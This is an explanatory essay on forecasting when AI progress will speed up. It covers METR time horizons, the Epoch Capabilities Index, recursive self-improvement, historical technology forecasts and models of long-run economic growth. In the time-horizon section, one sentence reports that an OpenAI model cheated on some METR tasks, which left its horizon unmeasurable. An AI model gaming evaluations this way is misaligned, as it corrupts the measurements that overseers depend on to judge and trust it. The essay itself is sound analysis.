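# Forecasting when AI progress will next speed up, and why one person's date is weak evidence

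## What would count as a new exponential phase of AI progress?

Governments, companies and research groups plan around forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and when. Often a forecast is just the year in which progress, already quick, will speed up further. Some people call that change a new exponential phase, others an intelligence explosion or a take-off, and they do not all mean the same event. A date for it means little unless the forecaster says what will grow faster, by how much and for how long.

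A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it doubles every d months, it multiplies by 2^(12/d) in a year. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives 7 months as the long-run doubling time of one much-watched measure of AI ability, and 3.5 months as its possible doubling time since 2024. Doubling every 7 months means about 3.3-fold growth in a year and about 35-fold growth in three years. Doubling every 3.5 months means about 11-fold growth in a year and about 1,250-fold growth in three. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and faster exponential growth as a steeper one.

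For forecasting, a workable definition of a new phase is a lasting rise in the growth rate of a stated measure of AI progress. This excludes a single jump after which growth continues at its old rate. Superexponential growth is a harder case because its doubling time keeps shrinking, so no month stands out as the start of a new phase. The table follows a hypothetical quantity that is now 1 and has so far doubled every 7 months.

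| What happens next | Month 0 | Month 7 | Month 14 | Month 21 | Month 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Fourfold jump just after month 0, then the old pace | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster exponential: doubling every 3.5 months | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Superexponential: a 7-month doubling, then each one 20% shorter than the last | 1 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 148 |

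A single measurement at month 14 could not distinguish the jump from the faster exponential, because both give 16. The superexponential is on the old trend at month 7 and barely above it at month 14, but far above the jump by month 28. It has no finite value at month 35, because its ever-shorter doubling times add up to exactly 35 months. A real quantity would reach some limit first.

Real data can combine these patterns. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and a trend two to three times as steep.

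### What people mean by it

In the plainest sense, which is the one Epoch AI tested, a new exponential phase begins when a measure of capability starts to climb more steeply. The cause doesn't matter, so it could be a new training method, a burst of spending or better data.

A second group of people mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the loop: a company hands coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner, and that model takes on a larger share of the work. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term more strictly, for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". If AI help doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays there, the result is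 the faster exponential in the table. Growth becomes superexponential only if better models keep raising the pace.

Claims about this loop often confuse labour uplift with the pace of progress. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher or engineer gets done in a given time. The pace of progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take to run. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive.

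Economists would look for a new phase in economic output. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and a new phase in this sense would be a large and lasting drop in that doubling time. AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of this. The AI Futures Project noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but one company can grow that fast without visibly changing the growth of a whole economy.

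The start date of the new phase depends on which of these meanings is used. Epoch AI's steeper trend begins with the reasoning models of 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and found a steeper slope from October 2025, according to findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also judged that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the extra speed by October 2026, while other causes had played a large part in late 2025. A mainly AI-driven acceleration would therefore have started sometime in 2026. A prediction of "2025" was a year late, correct or a year early, depending on the meaning used. Under Anthropic's strict definition, the new phase had not begun, since METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training,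 as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported.

A new exponential phase may have no exact start date. Anthropic describes a gradual change in its own work, in which staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write and edit whole files. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that recursive self-improvement has no fixed starting moment, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be more continuous. When the change is gradual, the date depends on how large a rise the observer requires.

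### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is how long it takes people, so a ten-second chore and a day of programming fit on one scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the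 length at which the curve crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works independently. The AI usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

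METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that when METR rated its longer tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale, they averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The choice of domain matters even more. METR (2026), a note by one of the original paper's main authors, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI has to operate a computer by sight. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates horizons around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks for software work whose results are easy and cheap to check.

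The measure is also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note defends the slope of the long-run trend rather than the reading for any one model, which seems the right way to use the measure. But a change of pace shows first in the newest models, where the measure is weakest. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and it did not endorse any of these figures.

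### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. Most benchmarks soon stop measuring progress because models reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into a single scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. If enough models have taken more than one of the tests, their overlapping results show which tests are harder.

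Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. For example, two benchmarks could both have a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

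The zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a model with a 10% higher ECI 10% more capable. Progress on this scale is measured in points per year, and a new phase would appear as a higher rate. The time horizon in hours instead follows a steepening curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the two charts show essentially the same picture on different axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself. In hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from under 5 to about 12, was bigger than all previous progress combined, but few people would describe those few months that way. The spacing of ECI points has a similar weakness, since it follows from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. Lewis adds that test designers target whatever separates the current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. He suspects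 that this could explain the 2024 acceleration in both measures.

His objection does not rule out every claim of a new phase. A sudden kink in a trend remains under any smooth change of scale, but a gentle bend may disappear. A claim like "twice as fast over the past year" always applies to one particular scale.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI. According to hugobowne's online notes, *Epoch AI*, it uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI emphasizes coding by AI agents, while the public ECI emphasizes hard mathematics. One index could therefore show a change of pace that the other doesn't, without either being wrong.

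### Milestones instead of rates

Some forecasters avoid the trouble with scales by asking when AI will reach a named milestone. The best-known milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the stage at which a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland and colleagues place the Superhuman AI Researcher roughly where a company would rather lose all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

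Both definitions compare AI without people to people without AI. A company whose AI has passed either milestone could still employ many people, because people and AI together may do better than AI alone. No company actually has to choose between having only AI and having only people, so somebody has to judge which it would prefer. It is also hard to tie the milestones to a measurement. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, and by August the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to it. A new phase is a change in the rate of progress, and that rate can rise well before AI reaches the level of ability that either milestone requires.

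### Dates as probabilities

A forecaster who is unsure when an event will happen can spread probability over many dates. Suppose someone gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 28% in 2030–2034, 12% in 2035–2039, and 8% later or never. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date with half the probability on each side, falls in 2029. An 80% interval that leaves out 10% at each end runs from 2027 to about 2039. If asked for the most likely year, this person would say 2027, but would also think that answer had a 75% chance of being wrong.

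Published forecasts usually give only a few points of such a distribution. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, also of the AI Futures Project, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, though the group's November forecasts have since replaced these figures. His median was therefore before 2030, and he left a 20% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after January 2035 or never. His forecast assumed that development would go as fast as was technically feasible, so a late arrival would not have counted against him if governments had slowed the work down.

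A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and each needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. For a new exponential phase, the rule might require the best ECI score in Epoch AI's published figures to rise by at least twice its average yearly gain from 2023 to 2025, within some 12-month period ending by the end of 2028. Without such a rule, two people who both say "2028" may be predicting different things.

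People can disagree about whether even a written threshold has been met. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to extensive non-public data, called it plausible that they already had.

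## How well were earlier breakthroughs and changes of growth predicted?

### Experts who misjudged the date

Forecasts about flight, nuclear energy and the world economy are old enough to check. Some of the most famous failures came from people who knew more about the problem than almost anyone else. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years, and the brothers flew two years later. *Great Aviation Quotes* traces the remark to a speech Wright gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, so he was recalling it seven years later. The biographer Fred Kelly, quoted in O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors*, has Wright saying "a thousand years". Both versions were far too pessimistic, but only about the date, since Wright had already written in a letter of 1900, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*,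 that he believed people could fly.

The remarks of Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, are better documented. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported within two days that he had called hopes of releasing the atom's energy "moonshine", and the journal *Nature* used the same word that week. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, defends him by arguing that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, which was a hopelessly inefficient way to produce energy. He gave no date, and according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that someone might release the energy before the world had learned to live in peace.

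That same month, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a better method, the nuclear chain reaction, while crossing a London street (If Anyone Builds It, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*). In a chain reaction, each reaction releases particles that set off the next. He did not yet know of an element that would sustain one. Physics Today (1976) describes him working through the candidates. He had not yet reached uranium when other scientists discovered that its nucleus can split.

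Szilard later recalled that he took the idea to Columbia University in early 1939, and that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, replied "Nuts!" and, when pressed, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. In March 1939 Fermi told the US Navy that a controlled or an explosive reaction might be possible, but warned that the data might not support accurate predictions. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, says that even in summer 1940 nobody could say whether a chain reaction was achievable. Fermi's team achieved one in December 1942, which doesn't prove his 10% estimate wrong, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

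People remember these stories because the expert was wrong and the event was enormous. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that writers list successes or failures depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. The three cases here make experts look too cautious, but a list of expected technologies that never came would make them look reckless. Neither list can be used to estimate how often experts are wrong.

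### Studies that graded many forecasts

Grading every forecast in a collection is a fairer test. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each forecast from 1 ("bingo") to 5 ("what were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The pass rate was about 80% for computers and communication and below 50% for every other field. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

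Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers a milder reading, that they merely thought each innovation had a good chance. He rejects it because the book gives chances of roughly 17% to 83% to a second list of "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener must therefore have put the innovations on the first list above 83%, but fewer than half of them came true. However, a list of innovations expected by 2000 can show only which technologies were late, not which ones Kahn and Wiener failed to imagine.

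*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared predicted dates with actual ones, so it could also detect events that came early. It used about 300 forecasts and counted one as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The success rate was 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones, even though the rule gave longer forecasts wider windows.

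Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the time span and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Errors were as likely to be too early as too late. New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) summarizes a follow-up with 1,055 forecasts, which also found that forecasts were more accurate when they covered short spans or used numerical trends.

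Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Muehlhauser worked, then commissioned a study of forecasts of ten years or more, which also covered population, energy and the economy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 423 of these forecasts. Trend analysis again beat expert opinion, and errors were again equally common in both directions. But forecasts of more than 20 years were no less accurate than forecasts of ten. Perhaps accuracy falls mostly within the first decade, though the difference in subject matter could also explain the result.

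*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports an average score of 76% for 81 forecasts about 2020, much higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel, and ten senior US Army scientists graded them. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 87%, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 65%.

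Much of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from the grading. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success if it was ready anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had arrived. If a technology forecast in 1995 for 2020 had appeared in 2001, their graders would have marked the forecast right, but under Fye's rule only a date between mid-2012 and mid-2027 would have counted. The graders could also give partial credit, so 81% of the forecasts pass if half credit is enough and 73% if more than half is required. Counting every forecast that pointed to a promising line of research raises the figure to 89%. Kott and Perconti also removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", left out statements too vague to grade, and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted.

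Muehlhauser's 2019 review concludes that studies of past forecasts show little about how feasible long-range forecasting is. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Nobody had recorded how well a simple rule or an informed amateur would have done on the same questions, so a 40% success rate might be impressive or poor.

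His criticism makes it unwise to apply any of these percentages to AI. The advantage of trend methods is better supported, since it appeared in several collections, but it is less useful for predicting a new phase, because those methods get their dates by assuming that a trend will continue and a new phase breaks the trend.

### Does Popper's argument rule out such forecasts?

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt such predictions. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know. A full prediction of tomorrow's discovery would contain the discovery, so the predictor would already have it today. Because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. He held that the limit also applied to calculating machines.

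Popper's argument is convincing as a claim about the content of ideas. A physicist who had predicted the nuclear chain reaction in full detail in 1932 would have had Szilard's idea a year early. But predicting when somebody will solve a problem does not require knowing the solution. If past problems of a certain kind each had a 5% chance of being solved in any given year, the chance of solving a similar one within T years is 1 − 0.95^T, which is 40% after ten years and passes 50% during the fourteenth. Popper accepted that his argument still allows some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will follow under stated conditions.

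Choosing 5% involves the same difficulty. Someone has to decide which past problems resemble this one, and how hard a problem is depends partly on the idea that is still missing. The Wrights found in 1901 that they could not rely on their predecessors' work. According to Kelly, Orville later called this encouraging, because it meant that they needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible. But they could not have known how much more they needed. Even Szilard, who had the central idea in 1933, could not have predicted the date of the first chain reaction, because nobody yet knew that uranium nuclei split.

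When progress comes from many small discoveries, forecasters have less need to know what each one will be. Statisticians can put error margins on the future cost of a technology without knowing which inventions will make it cheaper. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", was one of the best rated in Albright's study. They predicted what the technology would do without committing to how it would work.

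Popper's argument is therefore strongest against a forecaster who claims to list every remaining step towards a new phase, if one of those steps is an idea nobody has had yet. It is much weaker against someone who only asks how often such changes have happened before.

### Growth as a sequence of phases

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson asked that question about world product, the value of everything the world economy produces. Records of world product cover only the last century or two, so he used estimates based on population for earlier times. He described two million years of growth as three exponential phases, each roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. The table gives the figures from his preferred model in a May 2000 draft.

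| Phase | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world product it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | at least 9.2 |

The last row looks odd, because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. The explanation lies in how the model joins two phases. If x is the output of the old phase and y that of the new one, the total is

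(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the two outputs add up. A large a makes the economy switch sharply to the faster phase, and a value near zero makes the switch very gradual. Hanson's best fit for a was 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry, so in this model the industrial revolution was only about half complete in 2000.

Hanson's draft also includes a simpler model, the sum of four exponentials. In this model, the industrial phase has a doubling time of 15 years and became dominant in 1903. The model's average error is 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the preferred model. The two models fit the past about equally well, but their dates for the start of the current phase are 117 years apart.

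To date the next phase, Hanson assumes that the current one will last for about as many doublings as some earlier one. His simpler model gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier phase he uses. It gives 2162 if he uses the growth of animal brains, which he treats as a phase before the human ones. His preferred model gives 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed when he wrote. The December 2000 version of his paper concludes only that history "weakly suggests" a new phase within the next century, perhaps with a doubling time measured in days.

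Hanson's estimates had already changed a lot. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he used a different, investment-based model and expected a faster phase in about 150 years. Two months later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he thought one might come within "the next 50 years or so".

The hunting and farming phases are only weak evidence of how long the industrial phase will last. Suppose that the number of doublings in all three phases comes from the same distribution. Before the industrial phase began, its number was equally likely to fall below both earlier numbers, between them or above both, so the chance of landing between them was only one in three. With n earlier phases, the chance of landing within their range is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which reaches 90% when n is 19. In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial phase has already had more doublings than either earlier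 phase. The two earlier cases put no upper limit on how many more it could have, and they cannot show that another phase will come at all.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledges that many of them see a comparable revolution in human behavior around 50,000 years ago, which his model leaves out. He thinks later evidence supports him. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether the phases are exponential. He finds that total factor productivity, or how much an economy gets out of a given amount of labor and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount instead of a constant percentage. In his account, that amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so he counts three changes of pace where Hanson counts a single industrial revolution. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth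 Additive?*, report the same additive pattern across countries and periods.

### Growth as one accelerating curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits much the same history without separate phases. He starts from an equation in which y is world product and s and B are constants:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives a growth rate of s · y^B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, for instance because more people have more ideas that everyone can use. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. Without the random shocks and depreciation in his full model, each doubling of world product would raise the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling would take about 32% less time. All future doublings together would take about 3.2 times as long as the first of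 them, after which output would be infinite.

The shocks allow for chance events, such as an epidemic that might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. With them included, the model puts the median date of the explosion at 2047. Infinite output is physically impossible, so Roodman takes the result as a hint that output could still rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or that the world economy could collapse.

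Roodman's reading changes the question of when a new phase begins, because growth on his curve has been accelerating all along, and the farming and industrial revolutions are fluctuations around it. In Hanson's account, growth moves to a faster rate only a few times, each at an approximate date. Roodman's curve leaves open why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since the Industrial Revolution. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman argues that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth, so the past two centuries might be a temporary departure from the curve.

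Recent growth fits neither model well. By Roodman's figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. That is slower than the 15-year doubling time Hanson started from, and much slower than the 6.3-year doubling time his preferred model was approaching.

Roodman's model also gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that growth never explodes. That figure depends on the equation being right and staying right, which no amount of past data can guarantee. Hanson had fitted the same kind of curve to world product, and it reached infinity in 2004. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The world population growth rate peaked later in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% a year by 2020.

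## Why can the start of a faster phase not be read off the trend in advance?

The accelerating curves that researchers fitted to world history reach infinity at dates decades apart. AI forecasters have better measurements than historians of world output, but these go back only to 2019, and the forecasters' dates also come mostly from the shape they assume for the curve after the last data point.

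### Ten doublings

Take an AI model with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours, roughly where METR put OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. A forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. It has to grow a thousandfold, which takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97 doublings, or about ten. If each doubling takes 7 months, the wait is 70 months, until mid-2031. If each takes 3.5 months, the wait is 35 months, until mid-2028. If the first takes 7 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the ten together take

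7 × (1 − 0.9^10) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 46 months

which ends in mid-2029.

The threshold is also a judgment. Someone who thinks 2,000 hours is too low and raises it to 20,000 adds log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. That adds 23 months to the forecast at the slow rate, 12 at the fast rate and 7 if doubling times shrink.

Asking for a higher success rate works the same way. In the curve that METR (2026) fits to each model's results, the 80% horizon is

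h × (1/4)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or two doublings behind it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, puts the lag at about that: what AI can do half the time now, it can do 80% of the time 14 months later. So a tenfold disagreement about how capable AI must be moves the slow forecast by 23 months, while a twofold disagreement about the doubling time moves it by 35.

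### Several curves through the same points

The table adds a path on which the horizon doubles every 7 months until month 21 and every 3.5 months after that. All four paths start at 2 hours.

| Path of the time horizon | Month 7 | Month 14 | Month 21 | Month 28 | Reaches 2,000 hours | Reaches 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h | month 70 | month 93 |
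| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 4 h | 8.7 h | 21 h | 58 h | month 46 | month 53 |
| Change from 7 to 3.5 months at month 21 | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 64 h | month 45 | month 57 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months throughout | 8 h | 32 h | 128 h | 512 h | month 35 | month 47 |

METR says the error bars on a single model have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. For the first seven months, all four paths lie within a factor of two of each other. The fast exponential then pulls away, but the path with shrinking doublings stays within a factor of two of the slow one until about month 30, nearly two-thirds of the way through its 46 months. An analyst comparing many models could notice the bend sooner, because random errors partly average out. Errors from the choice of tasks affect every model, so they don't average out in the same way.

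The path that changes speed at month 21 best matches the idea of a new phase, and it is also harder to forecast. Until that month it is identical to the slow exponential, so even perfect measurements would give no warning. To predict such a change, a forecaster needs information about its cause that isn't in the trend.

Moss tried this on METR's data. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, treated tasks like exam questions of varying difficulty and fitted four different curves to the models' ability over time. One made the time horizon grow exponentially. A quadratic curve made it grow superexponentially, a power law allowed either faster or slower than exponential growth, and a saturating curve leveled off. All four fitted about equally well, and they gave these dates for a 50% success rate:

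| Curve | Tasks of one month: average date (95% interval) | Tasks of 125 years: average date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

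The exponential and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for month-long tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimate for that date "didn't really move from the prior at all", so it reflects what Moss assumed before looking at the data. The intervals in the table are too narrow because Moss had to treat METR's human completion times as exact.

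A METR researcher objected in the comments that Moss had left out models from before 2023. The researcher expected that only an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period since 2019 well. Moss then refitted all the data and got much the same result, except that a single smooth curve had trouble fitting a kink between the older and newer models. Data from a longer period can rule out some smooth curves, but these data also include a change of pace that none of them would have predicted.

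### What an epidemic curve can and cannot teach

Growth might also slow down. An S-curve starts out almost exactly exponential, bends as it approaches a ceiling, and flattens. For a horizon that starts at 2 hours and at first doubles every 7 months, a standard S-curve with ceiling K gives this horizon after t months:

K / (1 + (K/2 − 1) × 2^(−t/7))

While the horizon is far below the ceiling, K, the value of K barely affects it. After 28 months, the horizon is 27.8 hours if the ceiling is 200 hours and just under 32 hours if the ceiling is 20,000. That 13% difference is far smaller than the measurement error for a single model. Yet the curve with the higher ceiling reaches 2,000 hours in month 71, and the other never does. METR says this is one reason it doesn't fit S-curves to its own data. With only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings.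 METR also says it has seen no sign of the exponential slowing.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in spring 2020. Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to the early course of COVID-19 in Spain. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but fits to data from before the peak gave only a 26% chance that there would be one. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, which may have helped bring about the peak, so the low figure was not simply a mistake. Even after the peak, the actual numbers diverged from the most likely forecast within about two weeks, and the time until confirmed cases fell below 1,000 remained uncertain by about three months.

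The mathematical part of this also applies to AI. When growth compounds, small errors in the early numbers become large errors in the later ones, and the early numbers contain little information about what will change the trend. The Spanish lockdown probably has a counterpart too, since governments and investors can respond to forecasts of AI progress and so change what happens.

But epidemiologists had advantages that AI forecasters lack. They had new counts every day, and they knew that an epidemic eventually stops growing because it runs out of people to infect or people stop meeting. They could include that mechanism in their equations and still fail to predict the date. Nobody has an equally well-tested equation for AI progress. Castro and colleagues were also studying a slowdown, whereas a new phase would be a speed-up, which an epidemic model doesn't include. Their result is good evidence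 against confident dates based on early data alone, but it is not evidence about whether the pace of AI progress will change, or in which direction.

### How errors grow even when the trend holds

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast should be if the trend continues with some noise. They studied the costs of 53 technologies, which tended to fall exponentially, each at its own rate. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after an unlucky year the cost continues from its new level and does not return to the old line.

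A forecaster who stands at the end of m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average, then extends it τ years ahead. Two kinds of error build up. If each shock has variance σ², the τ future shocks add a variance of τσ². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats that error every year, so it contributes τ²σ²/m. For independent shocks, the total is

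variance of the forecast error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes, the numbers come out as follows.

| Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks (τ) | From the wrong slope (τ²/5) | Total variance, in units of σ² | Standard deviation, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5.5 |

At one year, most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. At five years, as far ahead as the data go back, error in the estimated slope contributes as much as the shocks do, and at ten years it contributes twice as much. The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same five changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses Farmer and Lafond's correction, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3) when errors are measured against the estimated σ. With five changes (m = 5), the expected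 squared error doubles.

Farmer and Lafond tested their theory by hindcasting, which means making forecasts for past dates using only the data available beforehand, then comparing them with what happened. After rescaling, the errors for many technologies, and for forecasts looking different lengths of time ahead, followed roughly the same distribution. This gives forecasters a tested error margin, which is stronger support than most expert dates have.

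If we assume for illustration that the yearly noise in the time horizon is half a doubling, the 70-month forecast for ten doublings at the slow rate has a standard deviation of about 1.8 doublings, or 12 months. The horizon would then have roughly a two-in-three chance of reaching 2,000 hours between months 57 and 82.

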